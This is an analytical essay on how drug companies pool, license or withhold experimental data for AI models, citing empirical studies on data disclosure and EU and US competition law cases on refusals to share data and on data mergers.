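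AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have since begun a harder project, AISB Bind. They will train a model to predict how tightly compounds bind, using structures, careful binding measurements and bulk screening results. Crystal structures from different laboratories are largely comparable, but binding measurements depend on how each laboratory runs the assay. MELLODDY used such measurements and gained little, although its models worked from the compound's chemical structure and did not predict how the compound sits in the protein. AISB Bind may therefore improve much less than OpenFold3 did.

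The same difficulty affects FAITE, a group of five companies (AbbVie, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and UCB) that is running a pilot for biologics. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* quotes Marti Head of Amgen as saying that data on these drugs often come from "different experimental conditions, using varied assays and formats."

### Who gets the model

Members join AISB projects one at a time, and those who take part in a project receive the model and own its weights. The contract separates what each member brought from what they made together. Apheris runs the network and develops no drugs, so members aren't sending updates to a competitor.

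Through TuneLab, Eli Lilly gives biotech companies free access to some of the models it trained on its own archive, and in return they let Lilly train those models further on their data. Aliza Apple, who runs TuneLab, called improving the models "the entire premise of the project." The biotechs' records stay private, but Lilly, a much larger company, gets what the models learn from them.

| Arrangement | What participants contribute | What they get |
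|---|---|---|
| MELLODDY | Training on their assay results | A better model of their own assays |
| AISB's OpenFold3 project | Training on several thousand structures each, and computing | Joint ownership of the new weights |
| Lilly TuneLab | Training on their data | Use of models that Lilly built |
| OpenFold consortium | Funding | Early access and a say in priorities |

Ownership of the model matters most when someone leaves. A company that quits the AISB Network can keep using the weights it helped train, and nobody can remove its records' influence from the other members' copies. If Lilly closed TuneLab or changed its terms, a biotech would still have its records but might lose the model trained on them. Customers who tune a licensed model on their own data face much the same risk.

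TuneLab could still be the better option for a small company. The company would not need an archive of thousands of structures or a say in a contract between large companies, and Lilly has already trained the models on its own archive.

### When a large archive meets a small one

Suppose two companies study a property that public databases barely cover, and each tenfold increase in records raises the correlation $r$ between predictions and results by 0.1. The large company has 100,000 records and an $r$ of 0.6, and the small one has 1,000 records and an $r$ of 0.4. A model they train together learns from 101,000 records.

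The small company's $r$ rises to 0.6, and its expected gain from the best-ranked of sixteen candidates rises from 0.71 to 1.06 standard deviations. The large company's $r$ rises by only 0.0004, and it loses its lead. A company with a much larger archive therefore has little reason to join as an equal. Jones and Tonetti's explanation for hoarding still applies, because a rival can benefit from the records even if they stay secret.

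When five companies with 20,000 records each train a shared model, each one's $r$ rises by 0.07, and none gets ahead of the others. This equal gain may be why the OpenFold3 project worked. Its members were all established drug developers, and each had several thousand structures to contribute.

A specialist company, however, can be a more valuable partner than its total number of records suggests, if those records cover what the others lack. Suppose all 1,000 of the small company's records are on one family of proteins, for which the large company has only 100. The joint model then learns from 1,100 records on that family, and the large company's $r$ there rises by 0.1.

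The averaging rule then determines whether the shared model keeps the specialist's knowledge. If each company's share is proportional to its number of records, the specialist has about 1% of the influence, and the model will mostly fit the large company's chemistry. With equal shares, each of the specialist's records counts a hundred times as much as one of the large company's. Merck faced a similar choice when it weighted Expansion's compounds.

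A large company might also join for reasons that the example leaves out. It can train the joint model further on its own records to keep an advantage on its own projects. It may worry more about an outsider such as Isomorphic Labs than about the other members. Or it can set the terms itself, as Lilly does. One biotech adds little to Lilly's archive, but a hundred working on different proteins could add a lot of variety.

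Members also have to trust one another's data without seeing it. A company could contribute its least useful records, or careless ones, and still receive the full model. The others could find out by retraining the model without that company's data, but with five members, checking each one would take five more runs of about a month each.

### A larger club

Critics can object that a pool just replaces several closed archives with a larger closed group. A 2025 *Nature* news article on the plan to train on companies' structures said the resulting tool "won't be open to academics".

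Pooling made the five members more equal with one another and roughly doubled their advantage over everyone else. About 10,600 public structures contain a drug, so a company that holds 4,000 private ones could train on about 14,600 by itself, or 1.4 times as many as an outsider. Together, the five members can use nearly 31,000, or 2.9 times as many as an outsider.

The projects also have overlapping membership. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson are in the OpenFold3 project, AISB Bind and FAITE, while AstraZeneca was in MELLODDY and is now in AISB Bind and FAITE. If each project makes its members better at choosing experiments, the same few companies benefit every time. A newcomer without thousands of structures has little to offer in return for membership, although it could probably afford the $35,000 of computing. Competition law sets some limits on how rivals may collaborate and whom they may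 exclude, but a company can't demand admission just because membership would be useful.

Defenders of the pools can argue that outsiders lost nothing, because those structures were private before the project and would have stayed private without it. Patients may also benefit if the members find drugs faster. The AISB Network is still recruiting, and Apheris earns more if more companies join. Sherman told Drug Discovery Online (2025) that the joint model's performance would be public, so outsiders could at least see how far their own models trail it.

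The answer is convincing about the total benefit but less so about power. A biotech that competes with the members for investors and partners is worse off if their predictions improve and its own don't, even if it still has everything it had before. Apheris also has no reason to make the model available to everyone, because companies join partly to get something others can't.

According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the MELLODDY partners intended to offer the technology to the rest of the industry for a fee. That would have let other companies run their own federated projects, but a company with no partners would benefit much more from access to a trained model.

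Drug companies also helped to pay for OpenFold, which develops open models, because they did not want to depend on Google, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. The OpenFold consortium releases its models to everyone with the code and training data, and the five companies started from one of those releases. Outsiders can therefore start from the same model, but they don't have the private structures that raised the share of correct poses by almost 18 points.

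Public projects are trying to close that gap by making new structures. OpenBind, a consortium that works at the Diamond Light Source in Oxfordshire, released its first data in May 2026. The University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery* (2026) describes 699 compounds bound to a protein from the EV-A71 virus, with binding strengths for 601 of them. It is one of the largest public sets for a single protein, though far smaller than the five companies' 20,167 structures. But the consortium measured everything with one standardised process, and anyone can use the results without being a member.

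## Publishing the results for everyone

Advocates of open science would give the results to everyone, not only to members of a pool like the one behind the federated OpenFold3 model. As Jones and Tonetti point out, data are non-rival, so a laboratory that publishes its records can still use them. Secrecy also leads others to repeat failed experiments. If ten companies each spend $1 million testing the same unworkable idea, most of that spending produces no new knowledge.

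Economists have looked for cases in which luck or timing made some data public sooner than similar data, because few owners would open half an archive as an experiment.

### Genes, gold and failed trials

The publicly funded Human Genome Project and the company Celera raced to sequence the human genome. The public project had to post its sequences online within 24 hours. Celera published a draft in 2001 on stricter terms. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use them for non-commercial research. But nobody could pass them on, and a company that wanted to sell a product based on one of Celera's genes had to negotiate a licence. Celera's terms stopped mattering for each gene once the public project had sequenced it too, and by 2003 it had sequenced them all.

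Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, followed 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced in 2001. By 2009, laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3.0% of them, compared with 5.4% of the other genes sequenced in 2001. Part of this gap arose because the public project had targeted the medically promising genes early.

Williams therefore also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project reached 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and the number of earlier papers on a gene did not predict which year. Scientists soon published at similar rates on both groups, but for years they had established fewer links to diseases and other traits for the genes that stayed restricted longer. The extra year of restrictions seems to have permanently set research on those genes back by about a year. Across all her tests, Williams estimates that Celera's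 terms reduced later research and products by 20% to 30%.

Scientists may have moved to other genes, in which case the total loss was smaller. Celera may also have sped up the whole field, since the public project brought its completion date forward from 2005 to 2003 after the company began competing with it. But Celera let people see its data, and a secret archive would probably hold others back more.

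Williams suggests why licensing didn't solve the problem as it should have. A company that wanted a licence had to describe its idea to Celera, which developed products of its own. Academics were unsure what the contract allowed, and one did not know whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

Public data can also change who makes discoveries. NASA designed its Landsat satellite programme with farming in mind, but gold exploration companies used the images to spot geological features. Technical failures and cloud left some regions without usable images for years. In *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, Nagaraj (2015) used those gaps to compare 9,493 blocks of the Earth's surface before and after good images of them became available.

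Companies were almost twice as likely to report a gold discovery in a block once Landsat had mapped it. Small exploration firms made about one in ten discoveries before Landsat and one in four in the mapped blocks. Their discoveries rose by a factor of 5.8, and those of large companies by 1.7. Nagaraj puts the benefit at roughly $17 million per block over fifteen years.

This is good evidence that public data can help newcomers catch up, but in countries with unstable politics or uncertain regulation, the images helped large companies and not small ones. Satellite images are also not records of past experiments. The results of earlier drilling would be a closer match, and companies might have guarded those more carefully.

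The third case concerns failures directly. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, studied drugs in phase II trials, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works, between 1997 and 2014. He measured how often companies dropped a project after a competitor had dropped a similar one:

| What the competitor's failed drug shared with the company's own | Change in the rate at which companies dropped their project |
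|---|---|
| Same disease and same technology | More than doubled |
| Same technology, different disease | Up 18% |
| Same disease, different technology | No change on average |

A competitor's exit leaves more of the market for everyone else, so companies that cared only about competition would have been more eager to continue. Instead, companies seem to have taken the failure as a warning about the technology. Krieger estimates that without this learning, phase II trials would have run for 3.7% more quarters in total, at a cost of more than $2 billion. Two similar drugs might also fail independently at about the same time, but his checks suggest that this doesn't explain the results. The study can't show that the companies were right to stop, and some may have given up on drugs that would have worked.

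### Myriad's archive and ClinVar

Harmful variants of the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Laboratories have found tens of thousands of variants in these genes, and most are harmless. To interpret a rare one, a laboratory needs records of other people who carry it and of the cancers in their families. Without them, the laboratory may have to report a "variant of uncertain significance", which doctors can't act on.

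Myriad Genetics, an American company, collected these records while its patents kept competitors out of the US market. It stopped giving data to a public database in 2004. According to *Choosing a BRCA Genetic Testing Laboratory*, several Myriad scientists and executives said that public databases were poorly curated and contributing would do more harm than good. By at least one account, though, Myriad admitted that it wanted to keep the data as a trade secret.

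In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that companies can't patent naturally occurring DNA, and competitors quickly began selling BRCA tests. But Myriad still had its database. The Gray Sheet's *Myriad Wields Proprietary Database To Protect Testing Market* reports that Myriad's president, Mark Capone, planned to use it to fend off cheaper tests after the patents expired or a court overturned them. *Myriad After Myriad* describes a similar strategy in Europe.

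When Myriad sued a competitor, Ambry, it told the court that a $100 million investment had helped build the database, the law firm Foley & Lardner reports. Myriad claimed that about 3% of its tests gave uncertain results, compared with 20% at most European laboratories. The database kept growing as Myriad tested 1.45 million people between 2006 and 2016, according to The Cancer Letter's *Myriad's Variant Reclassification Study published in JAMA*.

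Other laboratories pooled what they knew in ClinVar, a free database that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) opened in 2013, where they can post their classifications and compare them with everyone else's. Volunteers also recovered some of Myriad's conclusions by asking clinics for the company's old test reports with the patients' names removed.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical society asks DNA testing companies to share findings in public database* reports that a society of medical geneticists urged Myriad to share its findings in a public database. But Myriad's chief medical officer, Johnathan Lancaster, compared using public databases for test results to using Wikipedia, according to BioWorld's *Myriad study shows discrepancies in ClinVar database for hereditary cancer classification*. In Myriad's own comparison with ClinVar, 26.7% of classifications did not fully match. In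 most of those cases, Myriad had a definite classification and ClinVar listed "uncertain".

ClinVar looks much better when the question is whether the patient needs treatment or closer monitoring. *Consistency of BRCA1 and BRCA2 Variant Classifications Among Clinical Diagnostic Laboratories*, published in 2017, compared more than 2,000 variants across up to seven laboratories. For 98.5% of the variants, the laboratories agreed on whether the result called for medical action. Part of the difference from Myriad's comparison comes from how each one counts agreement. If one laboratory calls a variant harmless and another calls it uncertain, Myriad's comparison counts a mismatch, but this study counts agreement because neither result calls for action.

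Myriad eventually joined ClinVar. In *Myriad's Multidisciplinary Approach and Consistent Investment in Variant Classification*, Mundt, McGreevy and colleagues say that the company now submits its cancer-related classifications every quarter and that it contributed over 20,000 in 2023 and 2024. ClinVar's page *Myriad Genetics, Inc* lists 45,905 submissions in total, including some on genes linked to inherited diseases other than cancer.

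Outsiders can now see many of Myriad's variant classifications but not most of the records behind them. Mundt and colleagues report that 60% of the company's reclassifications rely on tools it developed. One of these, Pheno, compares the cancer histories of people who carry a given variant with those of people who have a known harmful variant and people who don't. It updates its estimate whenever another patient with the variant takes the test.

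In 2023, 0.3% of Myriad's reports included an uncertain BRCA1 result, and 0.7% included an uncertain BRCA2 result. ClinVar has probably closed most of the gap between Myriad and other labs for variants that several labs have seen. The gap is probably widest for very rare variants, because Myriad has the patient histories needed to classify new ones.

### New public archives

Persuading Myriad took more than a decade, which is one reason to create new public records instead of waiting for companies to release old ones. Several projects are doing this for drug discovery, with very different amounts of money and data.

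| Project | Funding | Data released or planned | A private holding for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBind | £8 million UK government grant | About 1,400 structures in two releases | 20,167 structures from five drug companies |
| LIGAND-AI | European public–private programme | Billions of screening records planned | More than 2.6 billion test results in MELLODDY |
| OpenFold3 training data | About $17 million of donated computing for the whole project | Mostly computed data | Hundreds of thousands of structures across the drug industry |
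| Biohub's Virtual Biology Initiative | $1.8 billion, partly in data and computing | Models and 1.1 billion predicted structures so far | No public figure |

After its first release in May 2026, OpenBind published 717 more structures in August, according to Colbert (2026), in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*. These cover the enzyme FatA and the enzymes that the dengue and Zika viruses use to copy their genetic material. OpenBind would need more than 25 further releases of this size to match the five companies' structures. The grant works out to about £5,600 per structure released so far, but the real cost is uncertain because the grant must also pay for later releases and the partners contribute too.

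The August release included OpenBind-0, a free co-folding model built on OpenFold3 and trained on public structures. Its top prediction was correct for 73.8% of the compounds on the viral protein from the first release. On the dengue and Zika enzymes, it found the correct pose in less than 8% of cases, even with 25 attempts. Further training on structures from the same protein helped only in some cases. A public archive therefore probably needs many different proteins, and OpenBind has covered only a few.

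LIGAND-AI is meant to cover thousands of human proteins, many of which scientists have barely studied. EMBL's *Powering drug discovery through AI-ready protein–ligand data* says Pfizer and the Structural Genomics Consortium lead the project's 18 partners. The project will add the raw data to a public repository and the confirmed hits to ChEMBL. If it meets its targets, its archive could have as many records as the one ten drug companies used for MELLODDY. But its results are about whether molecules bind to proteins, so they won't replace companies' records on safety or how drugs behave in patients.

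In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium released OpenFold3's training data along with the model and the code. Understanding AI reports that the data cost around $15 million to make, which was most of the project's computing bill. The data are mostly predicted protein structures and comparisons of related protein sequences, so the release saves other teams a large expense but adds few new experimental results. If the consortium's 37 members covered the whole computing bill, they paid or donated about $460,000 each on average.

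Biohub, a research charity set up by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, has a much larger budget, but the $1.8 billion headline figure overstates the new money. According to pharmaphorum's *Biohub raises $1.8bn for its 'virtual biology' initiative* (2026), the total includes NIH datasets that earlier federal grants worth more than $500 million had already paid for. The rest consists of $500 million from Biohub itself, over $500 million in measurements, modelling and computing from the US Energy Department over five years, and a combined $300 million from Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta.

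Biohub (2026) has already released a protein language model, a structure prediction model and an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures. Researchers used the structure model to design small proteins that bind to five targets important in cancer and immunology. Between 36% and 88% of the designs for each target worked in the laboratory. These tools could reduce the need for some private records, but predicted structures aren't experimental results, and it isn't clear how many new measurements the initiative will publish.

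### Would companies run fewer experiments?

The main objection to publishing everything is that a company has less reason to pay for an experiment if its competitors get the result for free. It might also wait for someone else to run the experiment first. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* sets out a simple model of this problem, and an example shows how strong the temptation to wait can be.

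Suppose two companies are considering trials of similar drugs, which will either both work or both fail. A trial costs $20 million and has a 30% chance of success, and a successful drug is worth $100 million to each company. A company that starts now expects to make

$$0.3 \times 100 - 20 = 10 \text{ million dollars}.$$

If a company waits for its competitor's published result and runs its own trial only after a success, it expects to make $0.3 \times (100 - 20) = 24$ million dollars. Even if the delay reduces this by 10%, waiting is worth more than twice as much as starting right away. Each company would then like the other to go first, so both may wait for a while. This calculation doesn't include the profit a company could lose by entering the market second.

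Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, found evidence of such delays after the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), strengthened its rules on publishing trial results in 2017. The rules made more failures public, raising the share of unsuccessful phase II trials that companies reported within two years from 60% to 75%. But the median length of a phase II trial rose from about 700 days to about 900, and the share of phase I trials that companies followed with another trial within a year fell from nearly 70% to less than half.

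A comparison of trials before and after a date can pick up other changes, such as rising costs, so Cunningham and colleagues counted how many trials of related drugs had finished without publishing results. Companies slowed down more when there were many such trials, and this pattern appeared mainly after 2017. The slowdown remained when the researchers left out everything after March 2020, so the pandemic can't explain it. This is fairly strong evidence that companies wait for one another's results.

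An earlier disclosure law, from 2007, had more mixed effects. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that companies became about 5% more likely to suspend a project and started fewer new ones. Academics had already begun sharing more, and the effects were larger for diseases where they ran few of the trials. But companies also matched their spending more closely to their investment opportunities, and serious side effects from their drugs became less frequent.

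Hsu and colleagues tried to estimate the law's effect on public health. They calculate that more investment would have reduced the years of healthy life lost by about 8% for diseases where the number of active projects grew slowly. They credit safer drugs with a reduction of about 9% for diseases where reports of serious side effects grew slowly. The calculations compare groups of diseases that may differ in other ways, so they don't settle whether the law did more good than harm.

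Disclosure also hurts some companies more than others. Wang (2024) found that published failures helped companies most in areas where they had little expertise, while companies with more private knowledge to lose were less willing to start trials. Kao (2022), in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, found that companies in more competitive markets were less likely to publish their results. Voluntary publication will therefore probably leave out many of the results that competitors most want.

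All this evidence comes from clinical trials, which take years and which companies must register before they start, so competitors know which results to wait for. Waiting makes less sense when a laboratory test takes a week and nobody else knows about it. An AI company that waits several months for a competitor's training results could fall behind. Disclosure could still discourage these experiments by removing the lead they give a company, but companies would probably delay their own work less to wait for others' results.

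### Old records and delayed release

Companies have a reason to delay an experiment only if they expect someone else to publish the answer later. Releasing the results of experiments that ended years ago gives them no reason to wait, so the objection largely doesn't apply to old records. The main remaining risk is that companies will start to expect compulsory release and invest less as a result.

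A fixed period of exclusivity extends the same idea to new records. Suppose a company can keep each result private for two years. If 20% of records become obsolete each year, as in the earlier example, about 64% would still be useful when the company published them, compared with about a third after five years. Celera's restrictions lasted no more than two years, and Williams' results suggest that even short delays do lasting harm. A delay could still be worthwhile if the company wouldn't otherwise have run the experiment.

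Governments or charities could also buy records and publish them at once. Williams suggests that a public body could have paid Celera a fee to put its genes in the public domain. A fair price is hard to set because the owner knows much more about the data than the buyer does. In 1998 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a solution for patents, in which the government would hold an auction to learn what companies would pay, buy the patent at a price based on the bids, and usually make it free to use. Occasionally it would let the highest bidder have the patent instead, so that companies had a reason to bid honestly. Bidders for an archive would also need to inspect the records, and a company that had read a list of failures would have learned something from it before buying anything.

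In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of its old complete response letters, which explain why it won't approve a drug in its current form. In September it added 89 more and said it would publish future letters soon after sending them. Companies had often left the bad news out of their own press releases. When Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 such letters with the companies' press releases in 2015, the press releases matched only 14% of the statements in the letters. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one press release mentioned this.

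The letters are useful, but there are few of them, and the FDA removes confidential details. They cover only drugs that reached an application for approval, not the far larger number that failed earlier. A few hundred documents would fit into a language model's prompt and might help it spot common mistakes in trial design, but they can't replace the underlying measurements.

Some advocates of open science want public funds to buy the files of bankrupt biotech companies. These can include animal safety tests, manufacturing records and full trial reports for abandoned drugs. When a company closes, its staff leave and eventually nobody pays for its servers, so the records may disappear. Buying them shouldn't discourage research, since the company has no more experiments to run. The money would go to its creditors, which might make lenders slightly more willing to fund risky projects.

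The price would depend on who else wanted the files. Records of a failed drug may attract no other bidders, but a valuable archive can be expensive. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a non-profit led by its co-founder Anne Wojcicki had to offer $305 million to outbid the drug company Regeneron. A public buyer would also have to check what trial participants had agreed to, remove information that could identify them, and withhold any results that could help someone make a weapon.

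## What competition law can do about a closed archive

If a company will neither publish nor sell its records, a rival could ask a court or competition authority to open them. But in the European Union and the United States, a company may lawfully hold the best records in its field, and even a monopoly, if it got there by running better experiments. Competition law applies when a dominant company refuses to share something its rivals need, when one archive owner buys another, or when rivals agree on how to use their records.

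### Refusal to share in Europe

The EU's courts worked out the rules on refusals in a few disputes, most of them about information.

In *Magill* (1995), an Irish publisher wanted to sell a weekly television guide covering every channel. The broadcasters each sold a guide to their own programmes and used copyright in the listings to stop the publisher. The Court of Justice ruled against the broadcasters because they were the only source of the listings, had no good reason to withhold them, and were keeping the market for weekly guides to themselves. Viewers also wanted a combined guide, and nobody sold one.

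In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper asked to use the country's only nationwide home-delivery network, which belonged to a much larger rival. Dirkzwager's *Platforms of dominant companies and mandatory interoperability* lists the three conditions that the court set. The refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access, it must have no objective justification, and access must be indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. The newspaper lost. It could sell through the post, shops and kiosks, even if those worked less well. It also had to show that a second network would be unprofitable even for a publisher with a circulation comparable to its rival's, not just for a paper of its own size.

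IMS Health sold data on drug sales in Germany, sorted into 1,860 small areas. Drug companies had helped to design this map and organised their sales teams around it, so a rival wanted to use it. In *IMS Health* (2004), the European Court of Justice held that a copyright owner's refusal to license is abusive only if the rival plans a new product that customers would want, the refusal has no justification, and it would eliminate all competition in the market that depends on the copyrighted work. To decide whether the map was indispensable, the German court had to consider how much drug companies had contributed to it and what switching would cost them.

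In *Microsoft* (2007), the EU's lower court upheld an order that Microsoft give makers of server software the technical information they needed to make their products work properly with Windows. The court loosened two of the conditions for such an order. It was enough that Microsoft's refusal held back technical development, even if nobody could point to a specific new product, and that it risked eliminating all *effective* competition.

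The energy company Enel wanted its app for finding car chargers to work on Android Auto, Google's system for car screens. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it. Castillo de la Torre, a European Commission lawyer giving his personal views in the slides *Android Auto (C-233/23)* (2025), notes that the authority had tried to fit the case into the Bronner conditions by arguing that drivers had no other safe and convenient option. The Court of Justice took a different approach, holding that a refusal can be abusive even if access would merely make the app more attractive (CJEU, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23*, 2025). Google could still refuse if access would compromise the platform's security or integrity.

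According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025), the court distinguished the delivery network in Bronner, which Bronner's rival had built for itself, from a digital platform, which exists for other companies to use. Authorities still have to prove that a refusal is capable of harming competition, according to Ashurst's *Does the Essential Facilities Doctrine stand after the Android Auto ruling?* It is unclear how much of the older case law survives. The Chillin'Competition blog post *Case C-233/23, Android Auto (I)* (2025) argues that the ruling could have a very substantial impact on Magill, IMS Health and Bronner, but stresses the "could".

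### Testing the claim on an imagined archive

Suppose the small company in the earlier example is a biotech with 1,000 results on one class of drug. It asks the large company to license its 100,000 results, and the large company refuses.

The biotech first has to show that the company is dominant. EU courts usually presume dominance when a company has more than half of a market, but a company with an excellent archive may sell few or no drugs. The biotech could argue instead that the records are a market of their own. IMS Health supports this argument because the court accepted that a market can exist for an input that its owner has never sold separately. But the archive is a separate market only if nothing else can replace it, so the biotech would have to show that the records are indispensable.

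The claim would probably fail on that point. The biotech can match the large company's expected gain from sixteen candidates by ranking about 150. It could also run new assays or combine public data with a general model. These options are slower and more expensive, but under Bronner a substitute counts even if it is worse. Even if the biotech can't afford 99,000 more tests, the court would ask whether a company of the owner's size could. The tests would cost about $50 million at $500 each, which many large drug companies could pay.

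The biotech would also struggle to prove how much the archive matters, because only the owner can test its model with and without the records. A court can order disclosure, but the biotech needs a plausible case first.

Competition law is more likely to help with a closed archive if nobody can repeat the experiments. Examples of such records are results from patients in trials that would now be unethical, or family cancer histories like Myriad's.

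The next condition is the elimination of competition, and to meet it the biotech would have to explain why other companies are still developing drugs in the same class. A better ranking model usually improves its owner's odds without shutting anyone out. Agrawal and colleagues' model allows for an exception in fields where a company without the records would never start testing, but the biotech would need evidence that its own field works this way.

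The new-product requirement is hard for the biotech to meet because it can't describe a drug it hasn't discovered yet, whereas the publisher in Magill could show the court a guide. The Microsoft judgment makes this easier, since the biotech could argue that secrecy holds back technical development in general. It is also unsettled whether the new-product requirement applies to an archive protected only by trade secret law.

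Finally, the owner could argue that it would run fewer experiments if it had to share the records. Microsoft made a similar argument, which failed because it was too general. A drug company could make a better argument, because each record cost it money and there is some evidence that disclosure makes companies wait for each other's trials.

Under Android Auto, the biotech might not have to prove that the archive is indispensable if the owner has already opened it to outsiders. A company that lets dozens of biotechs use models trained on its records, as Lilly does through TuneLab, looks a little more like a platform than one that keeps everything in-house. No court has extended the ruling to experimental records, and it may not apply to them. If courts did extend it, a cautious company would have a reason to keep its archive closed.

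Germany has gone further than the EU. Since 2021 its competition statute has listed data among the things that a dominant company may have to share for a fair price. A company that depends on another company's data can also bring a claim, even if the owner isn't dominant and nobody has traded such data before. The biotech would probably do better there, but it would still have to show that it needs the records to do business.

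### Refusal to share in the United States

The biotech would have fewer grounds for a claim under American law. In *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985), a company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint ticket it had sold for years with the owner of the fourth. It then refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the company because it had given up sales it used to want, with no convincing business reason.

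In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court put *Aspen* at or near the limit of antitrust liability. Verizon had failed to give competitors the access to its telephone network that a telecommunications statute required, but the court held that this didn't break antitrust law. It reasoned that forced sharing can discourage both the owner and its rivals from investing, that judges are poorly suited to setting prices and terms, and that making competitors negotiate can help them collude. The court neither accepted nor rejected the doctrine, applied by some lower courts, that owners must share "essential facilities".

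An archive owner that has never shared its records has no earlier arrangement to end, so the biotech's claim would almost certainly fail. A company that had licensed its archive for years and then cut off one customer when that customer became a competitor would be at greater risk of liability.

### Mergers between data owners

Authorities have more power when one data owner wants to buy another, because they can block the deal or attach conditions to it. They have done this several times with databases.

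| Case | Data | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hearst and Medi-Span (2001) | Drug prices, interactions and other facts that pharmacies build into their software | Hearst sold Medi-Span and gave up $19 million in profits |
| Thomson and Reuters (2008) | Company accounts, earnings estimates and analysts' reports | The companies sold copies of several databases |
| CoreLogic and DataQuick (2014) | Property tax and ownership records for the whole US | CoreLogic licensed the data to a newcomer, RealtyTrac |
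| IQVIA and Propel Media (2023) | Data used to aim advertising at doctors | A court blocked the deal |

The Hearst remedy worked best. Hearst, which already owned First DataBank, bought its main rival, Medi-Span, in 1998, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that large price increases followed. The settlement restored Medi-Span as a complete business with its own staff and customers. Medi-Span, now owned by Wolters Kluwer, still competes with First DataBank. But customers had paid the higher prices for more than three years before the settlement.

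In the Thomson case the companies kept their original databases. FactSet, which sells software to investors, bought a copy of Thomson's database of company accounts and still sells its own version. One company's use of data doesn't stop another from using it, so a regulator can create a second owner without taking anything from the first. But the copy would have lost its value within a year or two if FactSet had not collected new accounts itself.

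CoreLogic's remedy shows what can go wrong when a newcomer depends on the company it is supposed to compete with. CoreLogic had to supply RealtyTrac with data for at least five years. In 2018 the FTC extended the arrangement by three years, alleging that CoreLogic had left out some of the required data. RealtyTrac, now called ATTOM, is still in business, so the remedy seems to have worked in the end, but only with supervision.

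In the last case the FTC argued, among other things, that IQVIA, one of the world's largest sellers of health data, would have more reason to withhold data from rival advertising platforms once it owned Propel's platform. The judge found that the two companies' platforms competed too closely for them to merge, so he did not need to decide the data argument. The companies abandoned the deal in January 2024, and IQVIA could still choose who used its data.

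The same problems would be harder to solve in a merger of two drug companies with overlapping archives. A copied archive becomes outdated like any other, and its buyer might not have the assays, the compounds or the chemists who know why an old reading looks odd. Conditions covering the research organisation as well as the data would probably work better. When Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018, the European Commission made it sell much of its seed business, including research staff and facilities, to BASF, along with a licence to a copy of its digital farming products.

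Some purchases never reach a regulator. The EU's merger thresholds depend mainly on turnover, so a large company could buy a start-up with excellent records and no sales without having to notify the European Commission. Germany and Austria also have thresholds based on the price paid, so companies must notify regulators there of some of these deals.

### Veeva and IQVIA

IQVIA, which grew out of IMS Health, spent more than eight years in another dispute about access to its data. Veeva sells software that drug companies use to manage their contacts with doctors, and it also competes with IQVIA in selling data. In January 2017 IQVIA sued Veeva in New Jersey, alleging that Veeva had used IQVIA's data to improve its own.

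Veeva responded with an antitrust claim. Drug companies that had already paid for IQVIA's data needed IQVIA's permission to load them into another company's software, and Veeva alleged that IQVIA refused permission for Veeva's products to protect its own. IQVIA argued that it could not trust Veeva with the data.

The companies settled in August 2025 and announced long-term partnerships that let customers use IQVIA's data in Veeva's software. No court ruled on the antitrust claim, so it remains unsettled whether the refusals were lawful. Licensed chemistry and materials databases could lead to the same dispute, because several let a laboratory pay for records but not use them with the model of its choice. The Veeva case suggests that such a laboratory would wait a long time to learn whether the restriction is lawful.

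### What Google has to share

The largest data-sharing orders so far concern web search. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopolies in search and search advertising. Google had paid companies such as Apple to make it their default search engine, which kept rivals from getting users and therefore data. As part of the remedy, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to share a list of the pages in its index, with details such as when it last visited each page, and the user data behind GLUE and RankEmbed, two systems that help it rank results.

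The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to give other search engines anonymised data on rankings, queries, clicks and views. This duty doesn't depend on a finding of wrongdoing, because the Act applies to the largest online platforms once the Commission designates them as "gatekeepers". The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* reports that Google's first attempt removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries and shut out AI chatbots, so hardly anyone used the data. On July 16, 2026 the Commission therefore set out in detail what Google must do.

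| | US judgment | EU decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get the data | Search, search-advertising and AI companies with adequate security and a plan to invest and compete | Search engines and chatbots with search, with at least 50,000 monthly EU users and either two years in business or more than €50 million in capital |
| What Google keeps | Algorithms, ranking signals and finished language models | Algorithms and technology |
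| Price | Marginal cost | Cost of sharing plus a limited return |
| Permitted use | Search, search advertising and AI products, with no resale | Improving search, but not training general-purpose AI models |
| Duration | Six years, with at least two releases of user data | Up to five years for each recipient |

Both schemes are meant to keep recipients from relying on Google forever. Under the American judgment, rivals may also buy Google's search results to show to their own users, but for no more than 40% of their US queries in the first year, and the cap then falls. The EU's five-year limit has the same purpose.

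The American remedy is in force, but both sides have appealed. Google asked to pause the data sharing during its appeal, and Mehta refused in May 2026. According to Hoodline's *D.C. Judge Keeps Heat on Google Over Search Data Sharing* (2026), he thought the risk of immediate harm was low because any transfer was likely to take a while. He was probably right about the timing, since the plaintiffs must first settle the privacy safeguards with a five-person technical committee, and Google then has up to six months to build the system.

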